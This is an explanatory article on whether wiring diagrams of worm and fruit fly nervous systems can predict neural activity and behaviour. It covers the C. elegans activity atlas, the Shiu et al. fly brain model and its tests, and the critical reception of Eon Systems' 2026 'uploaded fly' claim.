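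A search through all the pairs found 53 that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between the others. Neuroscientists usually think of peptides as slow modulators that adjust a circuit over minutes, as in the crab's stomach, but here some of them seem to do the job of ordinary synapses. The worm may be unusual in this respect. Peptides travel by diffusion, which works well across a fraction of a millimetre, but Randi and colleagues suggest that this signalling may be slower or weaker in a mammal's much larger brain.

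The experiment has several limitations. The worms could not crawl, and even when free, this strain moved at only 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that some neurons in moving worms change which behaviour they encode as the animal's state changes, so a map from a still worm may not hold for a crawling one. Calcium signals are also slow, and the microscope imaged the head only twice a second. A synapse could pass a small voltage change that never appears in the calcium signal.

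Randi and colleagues also used strict statistics. They set a 5 percent false discovery rate, which implies about 65 false connections among the 1,310, and many pairs with occasional responses passed neither the test for being connected nor the test for being unconnected. The 6 percent is therefore a lower bound. Part of the poor agreement may also come from wrong assumptions in the wiring model, such as treating every synapse of unclear sign as excitatory. But a large fraction of the pairs joined directly by a synapse counted as unconnected in the living worms, and that mismatch does not depend on the model.

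### Missing data or the wrong level

The Asterisk essay attributes the long failure to a lack of data. When OpenWorm and Nemaload began, experimenters could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, and they could measure about three neurons at once. Good calcium indicators arrived between 2013 and 2015, after Dalrymple had stopped. On this view, the connectome was always the right foundation, and the project stalled because nobody knew the strengths of the connections.

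The other explanation is that a wiring diagram describes a nervous system at the wrong level. Much of the signalling bypasses the wires, the same wires behave differently from one state to another, and individual worms differ in their wiring yet behave much alike. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) reports two studies from Leifer's laboratory that bear on which explanation is right. The first compared the overall organisation of the wiring with that of the atlas. Groups of neurons that are densely wired together mostly did not match the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The best-connected neurons in the wiring diagram were mostly not the best-connected in the atlas.

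The second study, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), supports the opposite conclusion. Matthew Creamer, Leifer and their colleagues fitted a model to part of the atlas data and used it to predict the rest. They allowed direct connections only where the worm has synapses, and estimated the strength of each from the recordings. The model captured the responses well, even between neurons that share no synapse, apparently by sending signals along indirect routes. Models with a scrambled wiring diagram, or with none, did poorly. Leifer concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

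Together, the two studies favour the missing-data explanation, with a large qualification. The wiring shows where signals can go, but the connection strengths have to come from recordings of living animals, and nobody has yet found a way to work them out from the connectome. The fitted model's success also does not show that peptides are unimportant. A flexible model could attribute a peptide's effect to an indirect chain of synapses and still predict the response correctly, much as different settings of the crab's circuit produce the same rhythm. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the group, similarly complained to The Transmitter that the causes remain hidden inside the model. One way to check would be to test the fitted model on the *unc-31* mutants, whose synapses still work. If its connection strengths describe synapses alone, it should predict the mutants' responses about as well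 as those of normal worms.

### Models fitted to activity

Other modellers have also turned from building the worm out of its parts to fitting its recorded activity. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a 2024 study in which Simeon and colleagues pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The networks were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Their error fell by a factor of 1.57 each time the data doubled. From this trend, the report calculates that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the networks would still not model the worm's senses, body or wiring.

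Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, kept the wiring but made the problem much smaller. They modelled 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The activity x of neuron i follows

τ dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + β Σ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

The second term describes gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level. The third describes synapses, which act only when the sending neuron j is active. The strengths W come from the connectome. The strengths A are zero where the connectome shows no synapse, and Morrison and Young estimated the rest from 22 whole-brain recordings.

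The first term, f(x) = −2(x + 0.8)(x − 0.1)(x − 1) + d, describes how a neuron behaves on its own, where d is a small bias that varies between cells. If d is zero, a neuron at x = 0 has f = −0.16, so its activity falls to −0.8. A neuron at x = 0.2 has f = +0.16, so its activity rises to 1. Each cell therefore behaves like a switch with a low and a high position. When Morrison and Young fed in realistic signals, activity alternated between the forward neurons and the reversal neurons at irregular intervals like those in real worms.

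The model's 15 neurons make up 5 percent of the nervous system. The model cannot run alone, because its input is the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. It also leaves out the signals that the 15 neurons send back to many of those 112 in the animal. Morrison and Young had to omit PVC and DVA, two types of neuron strongly associated with crawling, because the recordings did not include them.

*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) leaves out the connections between neurons. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the paper's model treats each neuron as dependent on the worm's behaviour and otherwise independent of the others. This is enough to predict the worm's movement from neural recordings that were not used to fit the model, but the model does not describe how one neuron affects another.

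Any model with fixed connection strengths may also be inadequate. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) infers from recordings that neurons' influence on each other changes with context. It argues that maps averaged over many trials cannot explain changes in behaviour over seconds to minutes, since worms can learn within a single minute-long trial.

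### A plan to measure whole worms

In October 2025 Edward Boyden, a neurotechnologist at MIT, and Konrad Körding, who had co-written the microprocessor study, proposed to collect the missing data systematically. They argue in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that existing datasets are too small and come from different worms, so nobody can match one animal's molecules to its wiring and activity. They want to do all the measurements on the same animal, and to repeat this on many animals.

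An experimenter would first activate single neurons, or groups of them, in a living worm and image the responses throughout the nervous system, then preserve the worm and use expansion microscopy to map its synapses and the molecules at them. The live recordings would give a rule for how each neuron responds to the others, and a simulation would combine these rules. The molecular maps would help explain why each neuron responds as it does. Boyden and Körding would test the simulation by removing an ion channel or stimulating a neuron in it, then doing the same to a real worm.

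The live experiments alone would take about 380 hours at one pulse every 30 seconds, even if each of the 45,451 possible pairs of neurons were stimulated together just once. That is some 570 sessions of the length that Randi and colleagues used, and it allows for no repeats and no differences in strength or behaviour. Haspel and colleagues assumed thousands of hours of experiments in a similar 2023 proposal, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

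A reader commenting on the article asked why this would succeed where OpenWorm had not. The main difference is that OpenWorm built its model from whatever other laboratories had published, while Boyden and Körding would design the measurements around the model. OpenWorm has adopted the Princeton atlas as a test and plans to reject any software change that lowers the correlation between its model and the atlas below 0.5. This is a modest target, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

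If Boyden and Körding's model predicted the effects of new perturbations, the failures since 1986 would seem to have come from a shortage of data. Researchers could then remove the peptides, gap junctions or cell shapes from the model one at a time to see which ones its predictions depend on. If the model failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a supporter could always blame an unmeasured molecule.

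## Predicting fruit fly behaviour from a wiring diagram

A model built from the worm's connectome predicted its neurons' responses worse than a simple average did. Predictions for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* were more successful, even though it has about 460 times as many neurons. In 2024, a very simple simulation built from little more than the fly's wiring correctly predicted most of the neurons that make the animal stick out its mouthparts to feed. Part of the reason for the difference is that the fly researchers had an easier task. They predicted whether one motor neuron would fire, while the worm researchers tried to predict the size of every neuron's response.

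### The fly connectomes

Current fly models rely mainly on FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. They worked from electron microscope images that another team had released. Fly laboratories and volunteers helped with the proofreading, which took about 33 person-years.

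The map is less complete than the number of neurons suggests. Software detected about 130 million synapses. Proofreaders attached 94 percent of the sending sites to a neuron but only 45 percent of the receiving sites, because most receiving sites sit on fine twigs that are laborious to reattach. More than half of the detected synapses are therefore missing from the connectome. The share of attached sites varies between brain regions. If it were uniform, the losses would do little harm, because every connection would shrink in proportion and a modeller could compensate by making each remaining synapse stronger.

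FlyWire also omits gap junctions, which the images are too coarse to show, and cuts off many sensory neurons where they enter the brain. Another program estimates from the images which chemical each synapse releases. The map does not give synapse strengths, and Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) stress in their review of the field, *Connectomes*, that synapse counts do not translate directly into strengths.

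In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) reports about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. According to the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months, using an ion beam to shave the tissue away layer by layer, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. As in FlyWire, the receiving sites of synapses are the weak point, and only 40 percent of the detected synapses link two proofread neurons. The male map has the advantage that the brain and nerve cord come from the same animal, with the neck between them intact, so researchers can follow a pathway from a sense organ to the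 motor neurons of a leg.

A model of one fly's brain has a fair chance of applying to other flies. According to Dorkenwald and colleagues, a companion study by Philipp Schlegel and others found that strong connections in FlyWire largely matched those in an earlier partial map of another female. Berg and colleagues found 8,069 cell types that are the same in both sexes, 138 that differ and 360 that occur in only one sex. The main exception is the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, whose principal neurons vary greatly between individuals.

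### A brain of 127,400 identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of FlyWire into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons missing from that version were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye. Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations:

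τₘ dv/dt = g − (v − E)

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, E is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is its total synaptic input, which replaces the injected current in the basic integrate-and-fire equation. The voltage responds with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

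A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next cell, where it changes g by s × n × 0.275 millivolts. Here n is the number of synapses between the two neurons in FlyWire. The sign s is −1 if more than half of the sending neuron's output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, which the model treats as inhibitory, and +1 otherwise. The model therefore counts the roughly 7 percent of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, which is a crude way to treat neuromodulators.

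Shiu and colleagues took every constant except one from earlier studies of flies. They set the free parameter, 0.275, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a feeding motor neuron, at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

The equations make each neuron hard to excite. After a single incoming spike, g fades before the voltage can catch up, so the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at only 16 percent of the jump in g. A resting neuron must rise by 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike would have to raise g by 44 millivolts, which takes about 162 synapses. Most connections in FlyWire have fewer than ten synapses. A neuron therefore usually fires only when many inputs arrive close together or a few inputs fire repeatedly, and activity stays confined to a small part of the brain. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side at 10 spikes a second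 activates 45 neurons, and stimulating them at 200 spikes a second activates 455.

The network is silent without stimulation. It has no gap junctions, neuromodulation, learning or body, although other teams have since connected it to virtual bodies. It also falls short of a minimal brain emulation, because its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

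### Tests on feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed mouthpart. The motor neuron MN9 lifts its largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in all 100 runs. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights among the neurons, it fired in only 1 run of 100. The wiring clearly matters, but this comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had tuned the model's free parameter on this same response in the real wiring. There is also no reason to expect a shuffled network to carry a signal to one particular neuron out of 127,400.

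A screen of 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region was a much better test. Shiu and colleagues used optogenetics to activate one cell type at a time, in ten flies per type, and watched whether the proboscis moved. They activated the same cell types in the model at 50 spikes a second and checked whether MN9 fired.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
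| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 percent. But most cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. The positive cases are more informative. Of the 11 cell types the model picked, 10 did affect the proboscis, whereas 11 picked at random would have included one or two that did. The model found 10 of the 14 cell types that affect the proboscis, or 71 percent. The result also depends on the firing rate the modeller chooses, since activating the neurons at 200 spikes a second added five false alarms.

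Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent excluding the screen. Some tested the model against known results. For example, ten cell types were known to respond to sugar and trigger feeding, and the model correctly predicted the sugar response for all ten and the feeding effect for eight.

The model's unexpected predictions are better evidence. One group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that it attracts flies. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but less strongly than the neurons for bitter tastes, which could silence MN9 even when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated each group with light in real flies. Both groups suppressed the response to a weak sugar solution, but only the bitter neurons suppressed the response to a strong one.

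The model did nearly as well on water. When the researchers silenced neurons, they confirmed five of the six that the model predicted a fly needs to extend its proboscis to water, and four of the five that it predicted a fly can do without.

### Tests on grooming and walking

Shiu and colleagues had set the free parameter using the feeding circuit, so they also tested the model on a separate behaviour, antennal grooming. Flies groom their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons in them are activated. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, form 103 and 78 synapses on aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. In the model only JO-CE strongly excited aBN1, though from the synapse counts alone one would expect both groups to excite it. Calcium imaging in living flies showed the same difference between the groups.

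The model also suggests why JO-F does not activate aBN1. JO-F excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, so its direct and indirect effects largely cancel. When the researchers silenced those three neurons in the simulation, JO-F could activate aBN1, but they had not yet tried this in a fly. This is the kind of explanation Marr asked for at the level of procedure, although it covers only a small circuit.

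Sapkal and colleagues also used the model to study how eating stops a fly from walking. They activated walking neurons and sugar-sensing neurons together in the simulation and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking.

### Neurons that fire at rest, and missing peptides

Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, a neuron that drives the proboscis motor neuron MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that in a living fly Scapula fires at rest and suppresses Roundup, so silencing Scapula lets Roundup fire. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model will fail in the same way on any circuit that works by silencing a neuron that fires at rest. A modeller could add resting activity, but the connectome does not give each neuron's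 resting rate.

The model's other error is to predict that Usnea is unimportant, when flies need this cell type to respond to sugar and water. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, like the worm neurons that signal outside the synapses. They reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone. This had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neuron, so Usnea probably depends on neuropeptides.

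Raising or lowering the model's one free parameter by 30 percent reduced accuracy only to 88 or 85 percent, although the researchers also adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Whether the model treats connections as excitatory or inhibitory matters more. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in the fly, and about 24 percent of the neurons appear to use it. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent.

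The paper also warns that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong and that it may handle precise timing poorly. The model is best at predicting where a signal goes in a short neural circuit whose input and output are known.

### Training a model to see motion

To detect motion, a visual circuit has to compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier, so some of its neurons must respond more slowly than others. The connectome does not show these delays. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found them by training the network to detect motion.

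The model covers 64 cell types in the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye. The lobe's circuitry repeats in columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye, so the model repeats a locally mapped circuit across 721 columns, giving 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. In the model, all cells of one type have the same time constant and resting voltage, and every synapse from one type to another has the same strength. This reduces the number of unknown parameters from well over a million to 734.

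Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network on video clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small additional network decoded this estimate from the neurons' activity. It received only the activity at the current moment, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the fly circuit had to compare successive moments. Backpropagation adjusted the 734 settings to reduce the error. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

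The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points and compared the predictions of the ten best with results from 26 published experiments. Some cells in the optic lobe respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also picked out the T4 and T5 cells, which respond to motion in one direction.

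The trained models show how T4 cells could detect the direction of motion. A T4 cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the image and slower inhibition from one side. If a bright edge crosses the centre first, the excitation arrives before the inhibition and the cell responds. If the edge comes from the other direction, the delayed inhibition arrives together with the excitation and cancels much of it. Earlier recordings from T4 cells fit this account.

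Lappalainen and colleagues tested which information the models needed by removing some of it, and found that both the wiring and training on the task were necessary. Models with the full wiring but random settings still predicted cells' preferences for brighter or darker light well, but predicted their preferences for direction of motion poorly. Models that were trained but had only a summary of which cell types connect to which predicted activity poorly.

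The method depends on knowing the task, which limits where it can work. Researchers have known for decades that this part of the optic lobe detects motion, so they could train the model on the right problem. Most of the fly's central brain is more like the patch of cortex whose task nobody can specify. Even in the optic lobe, the model made mistakes. For example, it predicted the wrong response to a flash of light for Tm4, a cell type that provides input to T5.

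### One wiring diagram, many kinds of activity

The 50 trained models also differed from one another. T4c, a subtype of T4, responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in one group of models, but it preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the direction backwards were only 0.4 percent worse at the task than the correct ones. A modeller who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to trust so small a difference.

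A simpler example shows how the same wiring can produce different activity. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other through ten synapses in each direction. A multiplies whatever it receives by a factor a, and B by a factor b, but the connectome doesn't show these factors. A signal that starts in A comes back multiplied by ab. If ab is 0.5, a pulse of 8 returns as 4, then 2, then 1, and dies out. If ab is 1, the pulse circulates indefinitely, and if ab is 2, it grows.

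Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used a "teacher" network to stand for the real brain and a "student" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. A student trained to perform the teacher's task often failed to reproduce the teacher's activity. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could solve this, and the student then also predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons. Experimenters can use the theory to choose which neurons to record first.

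A few recordings can be enough because some combinations of settings matter much more than others. In the example above, recording A alone would give 8, 4, 2 and 1, which shows that ab is 0.5 and that B's activity also halves on every round trip. These values don't determine a or b separately, but their product is enough to predict how the activity fades.

The optic lobe models work the same way. Those that got T4c's preferred direction of motion backwards also swapped which of two cell types that inhibit it, Mi4 and Mi9, prefers brighter light and which prefers darker light. Choosing only the models with the right T4c direction was enough to correct both.

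How well a network's activity can be recovered from its wiring also depends on how dense the wiring is. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the networks' activity from the wiring and the task. The median correlation between the recovered and original activity was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also supplied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely wired, and synapse counts give some idea of relative strengths, so the fly is a favourable case for this method.

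Shiu and colleagues succeeded without any training because they asked mainly where signals go, which depends less on unknown settings. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) supports this explanation. It ran the wiring of a fly larva as a network without fitting anything. Almost all rewired versions with the same number of connections per neuron and the same weights amplified signals about as much as the real wiring, but they sent the input to different places.

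*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* adds a reason to expect that signals stay fairly local. In a simplified linear model based on the connectome, small groups of neurons behaved almost independently, and stimulating one group had little effect outside it, even though short paths join almost any two neurons in the fly's brain. Only perturbation experiments can show whether the living brain behaves this way.

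### Fairer controls and new recordings

Comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, has become a common way to argue that a connectome matters. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) explains why these comparisons can mislead. A modeller usually chooses settings that make the real wiring work and then uses the same settings for the scrambled version, which favours the real wiring. Tuning each version separately is fairer, but the best settings for a scrambled network may be ones that no animal has.

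The paper demonstrates the problem on the 50 trained models of the optic lobe. A mirror image of the connectome can do the motion task nearly as well as the original if it has its own suitable settings. With the original's settings, the mirror image did worse than a spatially shuffled connectome in all 50 cases. The test therefore measured only how well the settings suited the wiring, not whether the wiring could do the task.

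*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes stricter controls for the same models. Its scrambled networks have the same number of neurons, connections and trainable settings as the real network, and one kind also keeps each neuron's number of partners the same.

New recordings have mostly tested predictions that researchers reasoned out from the wiring without running a simulation. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, proposed from connections alone that three types of Dm3 cell in the optic lobe help the fly see shapes, with each type responding to edges at a different angle. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, recordings from living flies have since confirmed the Dm3 prediction.

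Two subtypes of a fruit fly neuron called TuTuA are wired so that each receives input from one of two visual pathways and inhibits the other pathway, which suggested that they act as a switch between the two. The wiring also linked this switch to neurons that control aggression. In a perturbation test, researchers used light to make flies aggressive and found that the aggression depended on the switch.

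Recordings could also supply the resting activity that Shiu's model lacks. *ApproxBrain* (2026) cites other researchers' connectome-constrained model, which was fitted to brain-wide recordings and identifies the neurons and synapses that sustain spontaneous activity. Phantom would be a good test of such a model. If Scapula fires at rest in the fitted model, activating Phantom should silence it and make MN9 fire, as it does in the fly. If Scapula is silent at rest, Shiu and colleagues' explanation is probably wrong.

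## The virtual flies of 2026

Shiu and colleagues tested their fly model by comparing it with living flies. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected the same model to a simulated body and released a video of the body moving in a virtual world. Millions of people saw the claim that a fly had been uploaded to a computer. Neuroscientists objected that the video was poor evidence of what the brain model could do.

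### Eon's fly

In the video, a fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to groom off dust, walks on and eats. Beside it, a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted the first version of the video. On 8 March, its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). Uploading an animal means transferring its mind into a computer. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Schons expects a mouse brain emulation in the 2030s.

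Two days later the company published a more careful account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team included Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon. They describe a loop with four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates chosen sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and spikes spread through the wiring.
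3. Software reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as "turn left".
4. Control programs carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of the hand-picked neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord.

| Behaviour | What Eon simulates | Neurons that Eon reads |
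|---|---|---|
| Steering | Taste cues from the food | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walking forward | No specific trigger given | oDN1 |
| Grooming the antennae | Dust that activates touch-sensitive neurons | Antennal descending neurons |
| Feeding | Sugar on the legs or proboscis | Proboscis motor neurons, mainly MN9 |

The body is NeuroMechFly, which another group built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints, and a physics program calculates the forces on them. Its walking controllers had learned to imitate real flies, and Eon modified them only slightly. These controllers move the legs, and the brain model only sends them commands. A neuron that fires 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in a 15-millisecond round, so the commands must be crude unless Eon averages over several rounds.

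Eon acknowledged several limitations. It had connected the trained visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues to the brain model, but described the resulting activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected what the fly did. The flickering dots, the most striking part of the video, show this activity. Eon's team reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The model has no hunger, arousal or learning. Eon also warned against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

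They compared their method to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not address how well the brain model controls the fly's body.

### Whether a short script would do as well

The critics mainly argue that almost any driver could produce similar behaviour. Preserving Hope's newsletter article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes replacing the connectome with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The rules would trigger the same controllers and produce much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of similar behaviour without a connectome. Eon's model also omits the nerve cord's roughly 15,000 neurons, which turn commands into coordinated steps in a living fly.

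The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can hide a brain model's mistakes, because it turns even a badly timed signal into a tidy step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also criticised the virtual world for presenting dust, a food trail and food one after another. There may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so a viewer can't tell whether the model is choosing anything.

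A hobbyist's attempt to rebuild the demonstration offers some support. Chemical Mind's *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes joining Eon's published brain code to NeuroMechFly in about three days. The fly shuffled forward because the program directly stimulated P9, a type of neuron that triggers forward walking, although it appeared to be responding to sugar. The author believes Eon's program does the same. An attempt at grooming made the legs flail wildly, perhaps because the author miscalculated their positions. This is weak evidence about Eon's own version, since the company had released the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body.

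To write the three rules, someone must already know, for example, that sugar leads to feeding, whereas Shiu and colleagues used their brain model to find that link in the wiring. But that evidence dates from 2024, and putting the model in a body adds nothing to it.

Andregg stood by his claim when asked about the criticisms for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), saying "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept" and describing different levels of upload. Preserving Hope replies that, by that standard, the 2024 model and every other model that uses wiring data would also be partial uploads, and the word would lose its distinctive meaning. Shiu conceded to a reporter that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and preferred to call it "an embodied model".

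The critics are right to object to the word "upload". An upload should preserve a particular animal, whereas Eon's fly combines one fly's wiring, a visual model trained on video clips and a body scanned from another fly. Treating emulation as a matter of degree is still sensible, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* scores models on seven dimensions. But placing a model on such a scale requires measurements, and Andregg's thread included only one.

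### The origin of the 91 percent

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly "has 91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, pointed out to The Verge that Eon's technical account did not explain the figure.

The four ingredients are those of the 2024 brain model, and the figure very probably comes from the same study. It matches both the overall accuracy Shiu and colleagues reported and the 10 correct picks out of 11 in their optogenetic screen. Eon has not said which one Andregg meant. Wissner-Gross's announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, credits the 2024 model with 95 percent accuracy, which fits the share of correct answers in the whole screen.

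These numbers all describe a brain model without a body. They don't measure how closely the virtual fly's walking, steering or foraging matches a real fly's, and Eon has published no such comparison.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted a simulated fly that walked realistically under the control of a worm's nervous system. The team built the fly, described in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), as a warning. They had started in December 2025 and hurried to finish after Eon's video appeared, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Eon had approached two of them, Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill, about a collaboration early in 2025, but no collaboration followed.

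The brain was a model of the *C. elegans* connectome, in which synapse counts determined the strength of each connection and the sending neuron's neurotransmitter determined its sign. The body was a simulated fly with 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensors that measured the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles changed.

To connect the two, Brunton and colleagues fed the sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random mixtures, so a neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee. An artificial neural network learned to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. It learned by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it scored higher the more closely the legs matched the recorded movements of real flies. Training did not change the worm's wiring or the random mixtures.

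The model reproduced the legs' joint angles and coordination. Yet worms have no legs, a fly's brain is about 500 times as large as a worm's, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is not an emulation and that we can learn nothing about either animal from it, because its parts have lost their biological meaning.

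Suppose, as a simplification, that a forward leg position produces one pattern in the worm's motor neurons and a backward one produces another. The trained network then only has to learn to push the leg back in response to the first pattern and swing it forward in response to the second. Any network that responds differently to different leg positions would work in the worm's place. Engineers use the term reservoir computing for leaving a complicated network untrained and training only the part that reads its output. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could replace the worm's, although they did not try one.

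The journal *eLife* published the paper with its reviews in August 2026. In its assessment, the journal called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but asked for more extensive analyses, a better description of the methods and a discussion of the deeper problems of modelling brains. One reviewer wanted the team to run the missing comparisons by shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with a random network.

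Two reviewers thought the model might have some meaning. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk by rhythmic stepping, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. One of them suspected that a behaviour such as visual navigation would be harder to produce with a worm's connectome. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in their simulated neurons to feedback from the stepping legs, which would make the worm's circuits irrelevant. The shuffled and random networks would help to settle whether those circuits matter.

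Even without them, the sphinx shows that realistic movement is possible with the wrong brain. How far this counts against Eon depends on how the company joined its model's parts. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join them, whereas Eon describes controllers trained in advance and links set by hand. In both accounts, the part that generates walking lies outside the connectome.

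The warning also applies to more careful research that trains a connectome model to move a body, such as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's wiring into the controller. Supporters of such training argue that it stands in for the tuning of an animal's nervous system during development. That may be true, but successful walking can't show that training found the same settings that development would have.

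### Fly brains that play games

The release of the male fly's connectome in September 2026 prompted a wave of demonstrations by programmers. Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulated sensory neurons, the program translated neural activity into game controls, and damage to the player triggered two dopamine neurons as a teaching signal. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes Jessica Paquette's Super Mario 64 version, in which the fly jumped and kept bumping into walls. Another virtual fly appeared to play Beat Saber, in which players slice blocks in time to music.

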